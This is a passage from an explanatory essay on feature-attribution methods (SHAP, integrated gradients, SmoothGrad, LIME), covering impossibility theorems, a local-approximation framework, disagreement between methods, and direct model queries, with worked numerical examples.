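Model B could describe how a drug's benefit depends on the dose, with a peak at 0.5. A patient who takes a dose of 1 is better off than with no drug, as the score of 1 correctly indicates, but would benefit more from a lower dose. The score cannot distinguish this patient from one whose benefit follows model A.

Suppose a rule returns "the output rises" with probability $q$ when the score is 1. The rule is right with probability $q$ for model A and $1 - q$ for model B. These probabilities add up to 1, as they would if we ignored the score and tossed a biased coin. The theorem extends this to any rule. The rule's lowest probability of being right among models with the property in question, plus its lowest among models without it, is at most 1.

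The problem remains with more features, because adding the same function of the other features to both models produces two models with identical lists of scores but opposite responses to feature 1. Neither model has to include an interaction, so the theorem would hold even if attributions handled interactions perfectly.

The model class must be rich enough to contain such pairs. The class of linear models is not, because a feature's score in a linear model is its weight times the difference between its value and the background average, so the weight can be recovered from the score unless that difference is zero. But a ReLU network with just three units can compute model B.

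### Which methods does the theorem cover?

The theorem covers expected gradients, because Bilodeau and colleagues define integrated gradients with a distribution of baselines, which is the same method. It also covers SHAP. For model B, the individual gradients along the path contain the answer, since they are 3 on the first half and −1 on the second, but averaging them into a single score of 1 discards it.

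SmoothGrad isn't complete, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the plain gradient can identify the model's behaviour in a small enough neighbourhood. In the table, SmoothGrad also does this when the noise is small. For model B, SmoothGrad's sign becomes wrong once $\sigma$ exceeds about 0.74, because more than a quarter of the noisy copies then land on the steep rising part.

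A method that escapes the theorem can therefore still be unreliable. With $\sigma = 1$, the rising line $0.77 + 0.23x$ has practically the same output and SmoothGrad score at $x = 1$ as model B, which falls there. One can build a similar pair for any fixed noise level.

The theorem concerns what attribution scores fail to reveal when a method satisfies completeness and linearity, as expected gradients does. Later descriptions of it can be misleading. Sarpong and Commey, for example, summarise it as proof that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once, and that disagreement between methods is therefore unavoidable. But in the one-feature example, all complete methods agree and are equally uninformative about the slope.

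### How much must one know about the model?

The theorem describes the worst case, so a rule that fails on some models could still work well on most networks that people train. But that is an empirical claim about those networks, not a guarantee. Model B is also not unusual, since many quantities help up to a point and then do harm. The sign of a score is much safer evidence if one knows that the output never changes direction between the background and the input.

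Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, work out what kind of additional knowledge would be enough. They start with all the models in a class that give the observed prediction, then keep only those that also give the observed explanation. They call the explanation informative if the remaining set is less complex than the starting set, as measured by how well its members can fit random labels (the Rademacher complexity).

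By this standard, even the plain gradient is uninformative about differentiable functions in general. A slope of 1 at $x = 1$ rules out model B, but functions with that slope can still behave in any way a short distance from the input. Gradients become informative if the model's slopes and curvature are small enough. For example, if the output and slope at $x = 1$ are both 1 and the second derivative never exceeds 2 in size, the output at 1.1 must lie between 1.09 and 1.11.

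Günther and colleagues analyse the raw gradient and state that many of their negative results carry over to explanations derived from it. SmoothGrad also uses gradients at points near the input, but a similar argument applies. A model can have narrow spikes that fit any labels at a finite number of inputs, and small adjustments elsewhere can restore the average slope. But enough noise limits the curvature of the blurred model $f_\sigma$, so SmoothGrad should be informative about the blurred model even when it is not informative about the original.

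They also show that an explanation can become informative if it is guaranteed to hold throughout a region. They call current explanations of single predictions meaningless for auditing when there is neither such a guarantee nor a limit on the model's complexity, and they doubt that these explanations could satisfy the right to an explanation in the EU's AI Act. "Meaningless" is too strong outside their definition. A gradient of −1 correctly indicates that a small enough increase in the dose will reduce the benefit, although it does not indicate how small the increase must be.

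### Eight methods as local approximations

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, describe explanation methods as ways of fitting a simple model to a complicated one. In their framework, a method draws perturbed inputs from some neighbourhood and finds the linear function with the smallest average loss there. They show that eight methods fit this description and differ only in the neighbourhood and the loss:

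| Method | Neighbourhood | The linear function matches |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Gaussian noise shrinking to zero | slopes |
| SmoothGrad | Gaussian noise | slopes |
| C-LIME | Gaussian noise | outputs |
| Gradient times input | input scaled by numbers near 1 | slopes |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | input scaled by numbers from 0 to 1 | slopes |
| LIME | features randomly set to zero, with exponential weights | outputs |
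| KernelSHAP | features randomly set to zero, with Shapley weights | outputs |
| Occlusion | one feature at a time | outputs |

For SmoothGrad, the loss is the squared distance between the network's gradient and the linear function's constant gradient. The average gradient minimises this loss, just as the mean of several numbers minimises the sum of squared distances from them. C-LIME fits the linear function to the network's outputs instead, and it gives the same slopes under Gaussian noise, as the section on SmoothGrad showed.

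For integrated gradients, the linear function takes the scaling factors as its inputs instead of the feature values. The derivation requires a separate factor for each feature, though all the factors are set to the same value. With a single shared factor, as Han and colleagues' notation suggests, the fit would determine only the sum of the scores. Expected gradients is not among the eight methods, but it fits the framework in the same way if the factors move each feature from a random background example to the input.

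Han and colleagues then prove what they call a no-free-lunch theorem. Let $D$ be the smallest maximum error, over all inputs, that a linear function can achieve. However well an explanation fits in one neighbourhood, there is another neighbourhood where its maximum error is at least $D$. The proof finds an input where the explanation's error is at least $D$ and builds a neighbourhood that contains it.

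For the product $x_1x_2$ at $(1, 1)$, for example, SmoothGrad's slopes give the linear function $x_1 + x_2 - 1$, while expected gradients with baseline $(0, 0)$ gives $\tfrac12x_1 + \tfrac12x_2$. At $(0.9, 1)$, SmoothGrad's function gives the true output, 0.9, while the expected-gradients function gives 0.95. At $(0, 0)$, the expected-gradients function gives the true output, 0, while SmoothGrad's gives −1.

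No linear function could be accurate everywhere on this square. For any linear function, adding the values at $(1, 1)$ and $(0, 0)$ and subtracting those at $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ gives zero, but for the product it gives 1, the joint effect. The errors at the four corners must make up this difference, so at least one of them is 1/4 or more in size. In general, if the joint effect has size $J$, every linear explanation, whatever method produced it, is wrong by at least $J/4$ at some corner of the rectangle.

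The no-free-lunch theorem implies that someone has to choose a neighbourhood before asking which explanation is best. It reveals little about the neighbourhoods people care about, because the neighbourhood where a method does badly may be far from any real data. It also doesn't establish that all methods are equally good on average.

*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) focuses on the difficulty with interactions. It proves that one score per feature cannot represent some very simple functions with a single group of correlated features, and it contrasts these with the complex, many-piece functions in Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem. The contrast is smaller than it sounds, because model B has only two pieces. The paper proposes scoring groups of features. In the study-room model, $3\,\text{book} + 2\,\text{desk}\cdot\text{lamp}\cdot\text{book}$, a score of 3 for the book and 2 for the group of all three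 objects would describe the prediction exactly.

### Choosing a method

Han and colleagues suggest choosing methods that recover the model when it is linear. SmoothGrad, the gradient and C-LIME return the coefficients of a linear model, while integrated gradients and the other methods return each coefficient times the feature's value. Han and colleagues therefore recommend the first group for continuous data and LIME, KernelSHAP or occlusion for binary data. They consider none of the eight methods suitable for features with several discrete values.

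The recommendation assumes that the user wants coefficients rather than each feature's contribution. Integrated gradients already gives the contributions in a linear model, and Han and colleagues acknowledge that a small change to the loss would make it return coefficients too.

The neighbourhood also affects which method does best in a test. In one experiment, networks were trained to predict life expectancy from 20 features of a country, and the features that each method ranked lowest were then perturbed. The methods based on scaling or deleting features did best when those features were replaced with zero, while SmoothGrad and the gradient did best when Gaussian noise was added instead.

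### Why the methods disagree

Explanation methods often disagree in practice. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. Of these, 22 almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. The interviewees cared about which features ranked highest, their order and their signs, rather than the exact scores.

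Krishna and colleagues then compared six methods: the gradient, SmoothGrad, gradient times input, integrated gradients, LIME and KernelSHAP. For a network trained on COMPAS, a seven-feature dataset about reoffending, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations on multiple predictions. On images, the rank correlation between SmoothGrad and integrated gradients was 0.001.

On tabular data, SmoothGrad consistently agreed with the gradient, and integrated gradients with gradient times input, while methods from different groups consistently disagreed. Much of this pattern follows from the methods' neighbourhoods. SmoothGrad and the gradient return slopes, while the other two methods multiply slopes by feature values. In the linear model $3x_1 + x_2$ at $(1, 10)$, SmoothGrad gives $(3, 1)$ and integrated gradients with a zero baseline gives $(3, 10)$. The two methods rank the features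 in opposite orders, even though both results are correct and the model has no interaction.

Even the correlation of 0.001 does not necessarily mean that either method failed. If pixel values are centred on zero, multiplying slopes by them reverses about half the signs, so signed rankings can be nearly unrelated even in a linear model. But the neighbourhoods do not fully explain how closely the methods agree. On news articles, the gradient-based methods correlated strongly with one another, although integrated gradients correlated less with the rest.

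Krishna and colleagues found similar or stronger disagreement for neural networks than for logistic regression, and suggested that the true explanation is harder to find for complex models. But in Han and colleagues' framework, the best-fitting explanation depends on the neighbourhood and loss, so there is no single true one. In a separate online study, 86% of practitioners' responses showed that they either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know how to resolve the disagreement.

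Disagreement can also come from having several equally good models. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no feature ranking can be faithful, stable and complete when features are strongly correlated and equally good models rank them differently. Suppose $x_1$ and $x_2$ are nearly identical in the data. The models $f = x_1$ and $f = x_2$ then make almost the same predictions, but a faithful ranking has to put $x_1$ first for one and $x_2$ first for the other. Retraining the network can therefore reverse the ranking. The only ways to avoid this are to misdescribe at least one of the models or to leave the two features unordered. This theorem concerns conclusions across several models, unlike Bilodeau and colleagues' result, and a faithful account of one trained network is still possible.

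### Asking the model directly

A well-specified question is often easier to answer by querying the model. This is Bilodeau and colleagues' main positive recommendation, and they prove bounds on the number of model evaluations required. For example, evaluating each of models A and B at 1 and 1.1 shows that one rises and the other falls, which no complete attribution can reveal.

The number of evaluations depends on the question. For a pair, the quantity of interest is the joint effect, with the other features held at their actual values:

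| Question | One feature | One pair |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of one specified change | 2 | 4 |
| The same, averaged over 100 background examples | 101 | 301 |
| Highest output for any change of up to 0.5, to within 0.1 | 15 | 900 |

The four evaluations for a pair in the top row are the four outputs in the switching formula for a joint effect. Averaging over backgrounds reuses the output at the original input, so each background example adds one evaluation for a single feature and three for a pair.

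The last row assumes that no slope exceeds 3. For one feature, 15 evenly spaced points are enough that every value lies no more than 1/30 from the nearest point, so its output differs from the output at that point by at most 0.1. A pair needs a grid of 30 by 30 points for the same guarantee, and three features would need 91,125 points, so exhaustive checks quickly become impractical. By contrast, 185 evaluations are enough to estimate the share of random nearby inputs with a higher output, with an error below 0.1 with 95% probability, however many features vary.

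Direct queries can also distinguish functions with identical SmoothGrad and VarGrad maps. At $(0.4, 0.4)$, the thresholded sum $\max(0, x_1 + x_2 - 1)$ had the same maps as a sum of two separate units. Raising either feature alone to 0.8 increases the thresholded sum by 0.2, while raising both increases it by 0.6, so the joint effect is $0.6 - 0.2 - 0.2 = 0.2$. The joint effect is zero for the sum of separate units, so four evaluations of each function are enough to tell them apart.

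Each query's result applies only to the case tested. In the study room example, removing the desk and the lamp reveals a joint effect of 2 if the book is present and none if it is absent. Queries also don't help us choose which pair to test, and an image has far too many pairs to test them all.
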